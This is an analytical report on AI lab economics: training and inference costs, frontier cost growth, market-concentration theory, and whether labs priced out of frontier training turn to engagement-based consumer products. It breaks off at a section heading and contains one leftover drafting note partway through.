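# How compute costs shape AI labs' turn to consumer engagement products

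## What is the claimed link between compute costs and consumer products?

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, that build large AI models. These programs learn patterns from vast collections of text, images and code, and then answer questions, write software or hold a conversation. Training and running them takes compute, meaning processing capacity, mostly from specialised chips. The cost of building a frontier model, one that ranks among the most capable in the world at its release, has risen steeply.

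Economists saw early on that high compute costs might leave few companies building frontier models. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several, while the firms behind the leader compete intensely. A further claim builds on this argument: labs that can't pay for frontier models turn to consumer products that make money by holding people's attention, and this turn changes where safety work gets done and where harm occurs.

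### Training and inference

Training builds a model, and inference runs it. In pre-training, the most expensive part of training, a developer passes enormous amounts of data through the chips and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a purpose such as customer service. After that, every user message requires more inference, which costs money.

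*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides these expenses into a large fixed cost for pre-training, a smaller fixed cost for each area of use that needs fine-tuning, and a variable cost for running the model. A fixed cost is the same whether the model answers one question or a billion, while a variable cost grows with use. Pre-training is also a sunk cost, because the lab can't recover the money once the run is over.

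If a model costs F to train, gives n responses before a newer model replaces it, and has an inference cost of c per response, then the average cost of a response is F/n + c, which falls toward c as n grows. If each response brings in p on average, the lab breaks even only when n(p − c) is at least F. If the next model costs three times as much to train, the lab needs three times as many responses at the same margin, a higher margin, or outside funding to cover the gap.

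*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as *AI Token Futures Market* (2026)

(Drafting slip: please delete the unfinished line above and this note. The paragraph begins below.)

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as a one-time investment. This is right for a single model but misleading for a company, which has to pay the fixed cost again for every generation. *Unit economics vs the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual reason: if a lab stopped training better models, its competitors would catch up, undercut it and take its customers.

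Vipra and Korinek called the marginal cost of running a model very low, but the total variable cost becomes large when millions of people ask for replies. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported that inference costs were squeezing labs' margins and that free accounts came with limited use. Inference also has an opportunity cost, which is what the same chips would have earned or produced in their best alternative use, such as training the next model.

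### How a lab can earn money

A lab can earn money from one model in several ways at once. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), lists most of them in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*: subscriptions for individuals and workplaces, charges based on usage, advertising and commerce on a free tier, and perhaps licensing later on. Labs also sell to developers through an API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model. *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (2026) compares this to buying gasoline. The developer pays for every token, a short piece of text, and bears the risk that its app never attracts users.

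Flat fees, per-response pricing and advertising differ in what an extra conversation is worth to the lab. Suppose a person draws u responses a month, each costing the lab c. Under a flat fee T, the lab keeps T − cu, so heavy use reduces its margin. Under a price p per response it keeps (p − c)u, and under advertising worth a per response it keeps (a − c)u. The last two formulas have the same form, but a customer who pays per response has a reason to stop when the work is done, whereas a user funded by advertising sees no bill.

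Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, derived a rule for showing an ad only if the immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer, which includes the chance that the user later subscribes. Higher ad revenue and more tolerant users favour ads, while more valuable subscriptions favour leaving them out. Training costs are not among these factors, so a firm with plenty of cash would sell ads whenever they were profitable, however much its last model cost. Compute costs seem likely to change the decision mainly when they leave a lab short of money, so that income now matters more than subscribers next year.

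Advertising may remain attractive even if inference gets cheaper. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly platform on which better answers require more compute but also make advertising more valuable. In the model, as compute gets cheaper, the platform can show some users fewer ads and still collect more advertising revenue overall. Ads can also fund useful service for people who would get none under subscriptions alone, though some other users are worse off.

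### Consumer revenue and engagement revenue

A consumer product is one that individuals use on their own behalf. An engagement product is a consumer product whose income depends on how often and how long people use it. A coding assistant that a freelance programmer buys for a flat monthly fee is a consumer product but not an engagement product. The programmer would rather have working software in ten minutes than in two hours, and the company saves compute if the work finishes sooner. Users of a companion app talk with AI characters for company or entertainment, so they want the conversation itself.

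Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers create an incentive to increase how long people spend and how often they return, when the most useful exchange might be a short one. Anthropic sells subscriptions and business contracts, so the argument favours its own business model, but it has theoretical support. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour. Because people act on impulses they later regret, some content changes that raise engagement make users less happy, while others make them happier.

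Still, advertising is an imperfect sign that a company earns more when people spend more time on its product. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company does not optimize for time spent. That describes design, and more use may still bring in more ad income. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that Character.AI, a companion-app company, earns most of its revenue from monthly subscriptions. Subscriptions can also reward attention if people renew because they keep coming back. A rough test is whether the company would earn less over time if users got what they came for in half the time.

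### The claim in four steps

The claim can be tested once its parts are separated. It is about frontier-ambitious labs, meaning companies that set out to build frontier models, whether or not they still do.

1. The cost of frontier models outruns what most labs can raise.
2. The number of frontier developers shrinks.
3. The labs that drop out turn to consumer products that earn by attention.
4. Safety staff and scrutiny stay with the few remaining developers, while some risks move to the rest.

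Step 1 is about costs relative to funds, so rising costs alone do not establish it. Good evidence would be labs that wanted to continue but sought the money and could not get it. Investors who readily fund new labs without products would count against it, as would cheap ways of keeping up. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that extra training spending buys a shrinking advantage over open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run. A lab might therefore stop even if it still had money. In its explanation of its change of course, which Willison (2024) reproduced, Character.AI cited the growing supply of other firms' pre-trained models. The test in each case is whether the lab would have continued if someone had offered to fund it.

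Step 2 can be tested by counting competitive developers over time, but the result depends on the standard they are measured against. Korinek and Vipra found a single model well ahead in 2023 and fierce competition a little over a year later, by which time many labs had passed that model's original version. This is evidence against a quick slide into monopoly, but it is weaker evidence about competition at the frontier, because the frontier had moved in the meantime. A fairer count would include only developers within a fixed distance of the best model at each date, perhaps a few months. A fall in that number, without newcomers replacing those who leave, would support step 2, while a steady or growing number would count against it.

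Step 3 has the least obvious mechanism. A lab that gives up frontier training no longer has to pay for it, so it is unclear why the lab would still need to sell attention. It may have investors to repay, an existing audience and ongoing inference costs, but these could equally lead it to sell software to businesses. A passage in Zvi's *AI Companion Piece* links the need to raise capital for compute with demand for new ways to make money, but this seems to apply most strongly to labs still buying compute for the frontier. *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's research in Economic Policy, likewise predicts that generative AI firms will face growing incentives to integrate with providers of consumer products.

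Testing step 3 therefore requires comparing labs that left the frontier with labs that stayed. If the step holds, the labs that left should have moved toward engagement products more often, and they should have done so after money ran short. It would count against the step if most of the labs that left sold products to businesses, joined larger firms or closed, or if a popular consumer app came before the shortage and drew the company away from research.

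Step 4 combines claims about safety staff, scrutiny and risk, and some could be true while others are false. Staffing records could show whether safety researchers cluster at the frontier. On scrutiny, some laws place extra duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing regimes of this kind and found that none attaches a duty to inference. A company that runs a modest model for a huge audience could therefore fall outside all of them. Consumer-protection or child-safety law might still apply to it, and strong enforcement of those laws would count against step 4.

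The risk that moves is also of a particular kind, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot rather than misuse of an exceptionally capable system. This risk may not move very far. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that engagement optimization is more dangerous at a big lab, which has the resources to train models directly on user behaviour at large scale. If the worst cases occur at the largest labs, step 4 is wrong about where the risk lies.

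### Rival explanations

Labs might leave the frontier, or end up with consumer apps, for reasons other than the price of compute. Founders and staff may prefer consumer products. Capital Brief's *Character.AI quits AI model race after 4b Google deal* relays an executive's account of a split between employees who wanted to train cutting-edge models and those with a consumer background. The price of talent may also drive a lab out, although Korinek and Vipra note that researchers favour employers with plenty of compute, so the effects of talent and compute costs are hard to separate. Another possible reason is a weak product, as Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* suggests when it reports that Character.AI had always struggled to generate revenue. Finally, merger law may encourage a large firm to license a startup's technology and hire its key staff instead of buying the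 company. This license-and-hire deal leaves the startup with its users but without the people who built its models.

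## How much does it cost to stay at the frontier?

Labs rarely publish what a model cost to build, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips a lab used and how long it ran them. Much of this work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses the database to estimate the cost of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. It counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, regardless of performance, so an expensive model that performed poorly would still be included.

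### Three ways to cost a model

The method that Cottier and colleagues prefer starts from the price of the hardware. A lab that buys chips still owns them when training ends, so the model should bear only the value that the chips lost during the run. Accountants call this an amortized cost. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar, and at the rate the researchers assumed, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. For a run of a few months, the loss is roughly

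cost ≈ V × (H / 8,760) × 0.32

Here V is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of the servers and networking. H is the number of chip-hours, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the initial yearly rate of loss, which slows as the chip's value falls. If a lab runs 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each for 100 days, it uses 24 million chip-hours at a hardware cost of about $26 million, although the chips cost $300 million to buy. The researchers then add the cost of electricity, calculated from the chips' power rating, the share of that rating they usually draw, the data center's cooling overhead, and the local electricity price.

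By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy. The $40 million is a fair cost to count against the model's revenue, but a newcomer that couldn't rent the chips would have to raise something closer to $800 million before it could start.

A simpler way to estimate the cost is to multiply the chip-hours by the hourly price that cloud companies charge. The results are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues consider them too high for most frontier models, because the developers usually own their chips or have private rental agreements. A startup with neither would pay closer to the public price, so the higher estimate may be more accurate for the labs most at risk of dropping out.

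The fullest method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation, fine-tuning and research staff. It takes much more work, and the researchers applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They assumed that total development took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final training run. For staff, they counted each model's contributors and estimated the share of their time spent on it and their pay, with a median of $330,000 a year.

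On these assumptions, computing hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%. Without pay in company stock, the staff share falls to 19–33%. This matters for a lab that is short of money, because paying in stock requires no cash today, while chip suppliers and cloud companies mostly want to be paid in cash. Compute therefore probably makes up a larger share of cash spending than the first set of figures suggests.

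### How fast the cost of a run has grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead, they estimated a factor of 2.5, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.1. The two methods give costs that differ by a factor of two, but nearly the same growth rate. The choice of models affects the growth rate more, as excluding those trained on Google's own chips, whose cost outsiders have to estimate, raises it to about three times a year.

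Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in cost. If costs grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive run would cost $96 million a year later, $230 million after two years and $553 million by March 2026. The March 2026 figure would be $320 million at the bottom of the interval for the growth rate and $976 million at the top. Cottier and colleagues extended the central trend slightly and projected a run of about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford.

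Costs seem to have grown more slowly since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database at each date up to July 2026. The record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is growth of about 2.0 times a year over three years and four months, which is at the bottom of the interval. The central trend would have given a rise of about eighteenfold.

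However, this is weak evidence of a slowdown. The chart would omit a more expensive model if the lab didn't reveal enough for anyone to estimate its cost. Cottier and colleagues also cite a much higher figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected developers to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run as early as 2024. Either the database lacks some of the most expensive runs or Amodei was counting more than the final run.

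### Why the final run understates the bill

Besides the final training runs of the models it releases, a lab pays for experiments on smaller models, because it doesn't know in advance which ideas will work at scale. It also pays to generate artificial training data and to train some models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this, or 9.6%, went to the final training runs of released models.

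Two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026, which let Denain and Wu check whether OpenAI was unusual. They estimated the cost of training each released model by converting the number of calculations into chip-hours, using an assumption about chip efficiency, and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Final training runs accounted for an estimated 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These estimates are very uncertain. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training costs, and without it the company's share drops to about 12%.

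At OpenAI's ratio, total research compute costs ten times as much as the final runs, well above the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues assumed. Cottier and colleagues asked what it took to develop one model, while Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research compute, including basic research that might pay off in a later model or never. The broader figure is the relevant one for a lab that wants to stay at the frontier, since the lab can't skip the research behind its next model. F in the break-even formula n(p − c) ≥ F should therefore include a share of all this research, and the salaries of the people who do it.

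Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing provides more recent figures. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.4 billion on research compute in six months, close to what OpenAI spent in all of 2024.

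Frontier labs' total spending on compute has kept climbing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. By the same analysis, OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. These totals include inference, so part of the growth comes from serving paying customers, whose revenue helps fund it. Even so, the totals have grown faster than the estimated cost of the most expensive training run to date, so the cost of single runs understates how quickly the frontier is becoming harder to afford.

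### What could slow the growth

The supply of chips is one limit on how fast a lab's compute can grow. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A lab whose compute grows faster than that has to take a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute doesn't go to frontier development, so there is room for this. But once the leading labs have taken most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

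In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier and colleagues identified investment as a key potential bottleneck, since developers will struggle to raise enough capital unless investors expect the returns to justify it. Money was still coming in two years later, and Hutcheson (2026), using Anthropic's expansion as a case study in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But Anthropic is one of the most successful labs, so this is little evidence that a weaker one could borrow on similar terms.

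The large technology companies that build most of the data centers are also running out of spare cash. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on reserves or outside money.

Even if growth in computing power slowed, though, growth in cost might not, because a given amount of computing could get more expensive. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip, made up 63% of the cost of chip components by Epoch AI's count in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Memory prices have risen sharply, which raises the cost of training even for a lab that buys no more computing than before.

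### The falling cost of following

Matching an older frontier model gets cheaper over time. A follower can read what the leaders publish, study how their models behave, and train on those models' outputs, a technique called distillation. It also already knows that the capabilities it is pursuing are achievable. If an earlier developer has released an open-weight model, the follower can start from it and skip pre-training.

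*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) projects that the cost of a frontier-class training run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion by 2030 if memory prices return to normal from 2028, or to $38 billion if the shortage lasts. Over the same years, it projects that the cost of reaching the previous frontier's capability will fall from tens of millions of dollars toward $5 million. A frontier run would then cost between 3,600 and 7,400 times as much as matching the previous frontier, up from about 40 times in 2026.

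For the frontier figures, Matsuoka assumes that the compute in a frontier run grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, while the cost of each unit of compute falls by 25% a year in the normal case and 10% in the shortage. The cost of a run therefore grows each year by a factor of about 1.9 (2.5 × 0.75) in the normal case and 2.25 (2.5 × 0.9) in the shortage. Over four years, the cost grows by a factor of about 12 in the normal case and 26 in the shortage.

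Both rates are lower than the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues measured, so the projection doesn't assume that cost growth will speed up. But it depends heavily on the starting cost. Poleg's chart implies a record run of about $400 million by July 2026, which would grow at the same rates to roughly $5 billion or $10 billion in 2030. Even the lower figure would be a thousand times Matsuoka's cost of replication, so the gap would still be large if the starting cost were far off.

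The $5 million estimate is more fragile because it assumes that the follower starts with an existing open-weight model. The follower then improves it through distillation and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. On that assumption, better methods and better free starting models lower the cost by something like 40% a year. But the $5 million covers only this last stage. Another company has to train the starting model, at far greater expense, and then give it away. If those companies began to keep their best models private, followers would have to pay for pre-training again.

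A company that follows the frontier spends much more on research compute than one replication costs, for the same reason that a leader spends much more than the cost of its final run. Denain and Wu's figures for research compute, covering about a year each, are $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax, against $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. Z.ai's figure is incomplete because it leaves out research on hardware the company owns. On these figures, OpenAI spent 23 to 35 times as much as the followers, which is surprisingly close to the ratio of 40 that Matsuoka gives for a single run.

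If followers save by copying, they should need fewer experiments and devote more of their research compute to final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found mixed evidence. MiniMax's higher share fits, as does Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for training. But Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle much, and it remains unclear how much of the saving comes from copying and how much from attempting less.

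### How far behind the followers are

Cheap replication would matter little if it took years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

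On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It scored 337, while the leading closed model scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. That delay was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the earlier flagships that Raschka lists were between 71 days behind at release, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and 130 days, for DeepSeek-R1.

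Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI found, using its own capabilities index, that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the lag on private tests is probably the better guide to how models compare on unfamiliar work. All of these comparisons use released models, and as Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones, in which case the true gap is larger.

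A lag of a few months doesn't by itself explain why followers spend so much less. If the cost of a frontier run grows 2.4 times a year, the run that set the standard three months ago cost about 20% less than today's, and the one from six months ago about 35% less. A follower that repeated the leader's work would save only that much by waiting. To spend a twentieth or a fortieth as much, it has to learn from the leader or build on someone else's model.

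Open-weight models aren't always cheap to make. Amazon can afford frontier-scale training, but Ergo still trailed Kimi by about three months. A developer might therefore be behind for reasons other than a low budget.

### Leading and following as businesses

Customers still pay for the best model even when a free one is only months behind. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and the price of a task collapses once an open-weight model can do it. Matsuoka compares the market for models to the one for luxury cars. A minority of customers with unusually demanding work funds the development of frontier models, while routine coding, drafting and document search go to cheaper models that are good enough.

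A leading lab must spend billions of dollars a year on research and has only a short time to earn that money back before cheaper models can do the same work. A follower can manage on a few hundred million or less, but it can't charge much for its model because other followers can use the same free models and published methods. A lab that stops trying to lead therefore needs an advantage that its competitors can't get for free, such as specialist software, a sales force or an audience.

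## Does economic theory predict that only a few labs can survive?

A frontier lab has to earn back its research spending before cheaper models catch up, so the number of labs at the frontier depends partly on the total revenue available to them. Several economic models of how many firms a market can support suggest that AI will have a few labs at the frontier and many companies behind them that earn little. The prediction of a few frontier labs depends on conditions that are only partly met.

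### The natural monopoly argument

A lab that sells q responses has an average cost of F/q + c, where F now includes research and c is still the inference cost per response. Suppose F is $4 billion, c is one cent, and customers want a trillion responses. One lab serving everyone has an average cost of 1.4 cents. Two labs with half the customers each have an average cost of 1.8 cents, because both pay for research. The market is a natural monopoly because one lab can serve it at a lower total cost than two.

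Vipra and Korinek gave further reasons to expect few firms at the frontier. A lab can adapt one model to many uses, which spreads F over more customers. Engineers who can build frontier models are scarce, so a newcomer usually has to hire them away from the leaders. Behind the frontier, people and chips are easier to find and the models are smaller. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected a few dominant firms to set the price of the best models while the others competed for the remaining demand.

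This argument is about costs, and a market can hold more firms than would be cheapest while investors cover the losses. Korinek and Vipra compared the crowded market of late 2024, when 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, to the early years of digital platforms, when many firms entered and lost money until only one or a few remained and could charge high prices. Economies of scale and user inertia could push AI the same way. But network effects are weaker in AI than on those platforms, because a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join.

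### How many labs can cover their costs?

A simple model gives the number of labs that can survive. Suppose customers spend a total of S a year on AI models whatever the price, so halving the price doubles the number of responses they buy (unit-elastic demand). N identical labs each pay F a year for research and training. Each lab decides how many responses to offer, taking the others' output as given, and the price adjusts until every response is sold (Cournot competition).

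If a lab offers q responses out of a total of Q, the price is S/Q and the lab's profit is Sq/Q − cq − F. One more response adds S(Q − q)/Q² to its revenue, which is less than the price because the extra output makes all its other responses cheaper too. The lab expands until this equals c. With N identical labs, Q = Nq, and the price works out at

p = cN/(N − 1)

Each lab then has revenue of S/N and spends a fraction (N − 1)/N of it on inference, which leaves S/N² to cover F. Labs keep entering as long as S/N² is more than F, so the market can hold

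N = √(S/F)

If total market revenue S is $100 billion and each lab's research cost F is $4 billion, the market can support five labs. Each earns $20 billion in revenue, spends $16 billion on inference and spends the remaining $4 billion on research. If F rises to $16 billion, the formula gives 2.5, so the market can support only two labs. Each would have $25 billion left after inference, but a third lab would reduce that to about $11 billion, less than the $16 billion each needs for research. To support five labs at that research cost, the market would have to grow to $400 billion.

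In early 2026, Anthropic was spending at least about $9 billion a year on research compute, not counting salaries. If every frontier lab had to spend $9 billion a year, five of them would need a market of $225 billion a year.

Korinek and Vipra described the same two forces. Rising costs quickly reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, while better models make the market larger. They thought it unclear which would happen faster. They also suggested that labs' recognition that rising costs leave room for fewer firms played an important role in the 2024 deals in which larger companies took on the staff of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI.

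Because F is a sunk cost, a lab that can't recover it will still sell its current model as long as the price is above c. The formula therefore gives the maximum number of labs that can afford to train the next model. That number could fall without a drop in the number of models on sale today.

### How hard do labs compete on price?

The result also depends on how labs compete. If two labs had identical models and kept undercutting each other, the price would fall to c and neither could recover any of F. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and the market could then support only one lab. Korinek and Vipra thought the market in late 2024 was close to Bertrand competition, since many observers believed leading labs' prices barely covered their inference costs.

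Later data suggest less aggressive pricing. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Most closed models kept their launch price while they were on sale. In a typical week, 1.8% of closed-model prices changed, compared with 5.5% of open-model prices.

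Even companies running the same open-weight model competed less fiercely than Bertrand competition implies. The researchers estimated that a company cutting its price by 1% sold about 1.1% more tokens, whereas under Bertrand competition the cheapest seller would make almost all the sales. This is a short-run estimate, and some of the effect comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses sellers partly by price. Stable prices also don't prove that labs have healthy margins. But the evidence gives little reason to think that price wars alone will leave only one lab.

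### When labs choose how much to spend

So far F has been a fixed number, but labs choose it. A frontier model only has to be close to the best, so staying at the frontier would cost less if every lab spent less. The economist John Sutton called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost, meaning that firms choose its size to beat their rivals on quality. He and Avner Shaked argued in *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (1987) that some industries must stay concentrated however large the economy becomes, and they used this idea to study how research and advertising affect market structure.

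The reward for a better model grows with the market. An improvement that wins an extra 1% of sales brings in $1 billion a year if S is $100 billion and $4 billion if S is $400 billion, so labs will pay about four times as much for it. Suppose that each lab ends up spending a fixed fraction k of the market, so that F = kS. Then

N = √(S/kS) = √(1/k)

If k is 4%, F rises from $4 billion to $16 billion as the market grows from $100 billion to $400 billion, and the market supports five labs at either size. If F had stayed at $4 billion, the larger market would have supported ten.

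The size of k depends on how quickly costs rise with quality. Return to the Cournot model, but let customers buy whichever model gives them the most quality per dollar. Call a model 1% better if customers would pay 1% more for it, and suppose that making it 1% better raises F by β%. Each lab increases its spending until the next improvement would cost more than it earns, which happens when

F = 2S(N − 1)²/(βN³)

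A lab can cover this only if it is no more than S/N². Putting the two together, S cancels out, and N labs can survive only if

(N − 1)²/N ≤ β/2

Whatever its size, the market can hold at most two labs if β is 2 and at most six if β is 10. When improvements are cheap relative to the customers they win, labs keep outspending each other until few of them can cover the cost. A higher β means that the cost of improvements rises more steeply, so labs gain less by outspending each other and stop sooner, which leaves room for more of them.

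β is hard to estimate for AI because benchmark scores don't measure how much more customers would pay for a better model. The theory gives a reason to expect few labs even in an enormous market, but without β we can't use it to predict whether there will be two or six.

### A limit that doesn't depend on research costs

Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, proved a related result that holds however low fixed costs are. In their model, the quality of each firm's product is fixed, development costs are already spent, and each customer buys one unit from one firm or nothing. At equal prices, everyone would choose the better product, though richer customers would pay more for it. If the cost of making each unit rises only slowly with quality, only a limited number of firms can win customers while charging more than that cost. The limit depends on customers' tastes and incomes,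 and a larger market doesn't raise it.

Two labs are enough to show how this works. Suppose their models cost the same to run, but the leader's is better by an amount g. Customers are spread evenly between those who would pay a for each unit of quality and those who would pay b, and everyone buys one of the two models. When each lab sets its best price given the other's, their margins over running costs are

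leader: g(2b − a)/3

follower: g(b − 2a)/3

If b is four times a, the leader earns 7ga/3 per customer and the follower earns 2ga/3. But if b is less than twice a, the follower can't sell anything above cost, because the leader earns more by lowering its price enough to win even the least demanding customers than by leaving them to the follower.

So the result holds only if customers are willing to pay fairly similar amounts. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* analyses the opposite case, where those amounts differ enough that a larger market supports more firms.

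Running costs matter for a similar reason. If the better model costs much more to run, some customers will prefer the worse one even when both sell at cost. Customers then disagree about which product is the best buy, and there can be room for another firm between any two existing ones. The original proof assumes a constant cost per unit. Lahmandi-Ayed's *Natural Oligopolies* shows that the limit on the number of firms also holds under increasing returns, where average cost falls as output rises, which is a better description of AI.

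### Do customers pay for the best model?

Many customers don't use the best model. Demirer and colleagues scored models on an index of benchmark results, and the best model scored more than 0.7 in December 2025. About 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored 0.6 or less. Models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for those used for translation.

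The prices customers paid varied even more. People using models for search engine optimization paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, about eight times the $0.17 that translation users paid. Customers may be willing to pay more than they do, but a gap this wide suggests that their willingness to pay differs by much more than the factor of two in the two-lab example. This condition probably fails for the market as a whole.

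These figures count tokens, though, and frontier models cost much more per token, so their share of revenue must be higher than their share of tokens. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly app developers, and the data leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly.

Customers disagree about which model is best. At the end of 2025, Google's models led in just over half of usage categories. Programmers had preferred Anthropic's models until Elon Musk's xAI released a fast coding model. Usage was much more concentrated within single categories than across the whole market. In programming, health and marketing, it was about as concentrated as it would be if two or three firms of equal size shared each category.

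Competition over quality doesn't seem to explain this pattern, although the pattern looks like a smaller version of what the theory predicts. The most concentrated category was translation, where customers used the weakest models and paid some of the lowest prices. If labs were driving each other out by spending on quality, programming should have been more concentrated than translation.

The condition on running costs has also become harder to meet. Reasoning models generate extra text to work through a problem before they answer, so part of their quality comes from more inference. This makes better answers more expensive to produce and gives customers with easy tasks a reason to choose a simpler model. Weaker models should therefore have more room than they did when quality came almost entirely from training.

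### Do customers use several models at once?

Shaked and Sutton assumed that each customer buys from one firm. If customers used several models, a lab could survive as many people's second choice. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, found that four popular apps each used a mix of models. But an app has many users, and each of them might use only one model.

Using Azure data on individual firms, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. However, most firms that used several models still did more than 90% of their work with one, which suggests that they were mainly trying out the others. On this evidence, the assumption of one supplier is a reasonable approximation for businesses.

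It may be less accurate than it looks, because Azure sold only some of the leading models during this period. OpenAI's were the only widely used closed models it offered, so a firm that used OpenAI's models through Azure and Anthropic's through Amazon would appear to have a single supplier.

Customers who use one model at a time may still switch often. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. A lab that falls behind can therefore lose its customers quickly but can win them back with a better model.

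### Does spending reliably buy quality?

Labs would have little reason to keep raising F if spending more didn't improve model quality. Korinek and Vipra point to scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more training compute and so make the investment less risky. They also cite xAI, which had a top-three model within 17 months of its founding. In their view, this showed that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter.

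Heavy spending seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a lab to lead. Meta and Amazon have both spent heavily, but Meta's models trailed the leaders, and Amazon's best open-weight model was well behind a Chinese competitor's in late 2026. Scaling laws also predict only how a model will perform on average, not whether customers will prefer it.

A lab's lead may also make its later improvements cheaper. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the lab with the best internal models uses them to develop the next generation faster. If progress doesn't become too difficult, the leader could keep widening its lead over rivals that spend the same amount. That would push the market toward monopoly more strongly than anything in Sutton's theory, where every lab can buy quality on the same terms.

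The available counts don't show how many labs have stopped competing. The total number of companies that had ever offered closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, so no new ones joined. But this total doesn't fall when a company drops out, so it doesn't show whether any of the ten had stopped trying to build frontier models.

### Open weights, copying and switching

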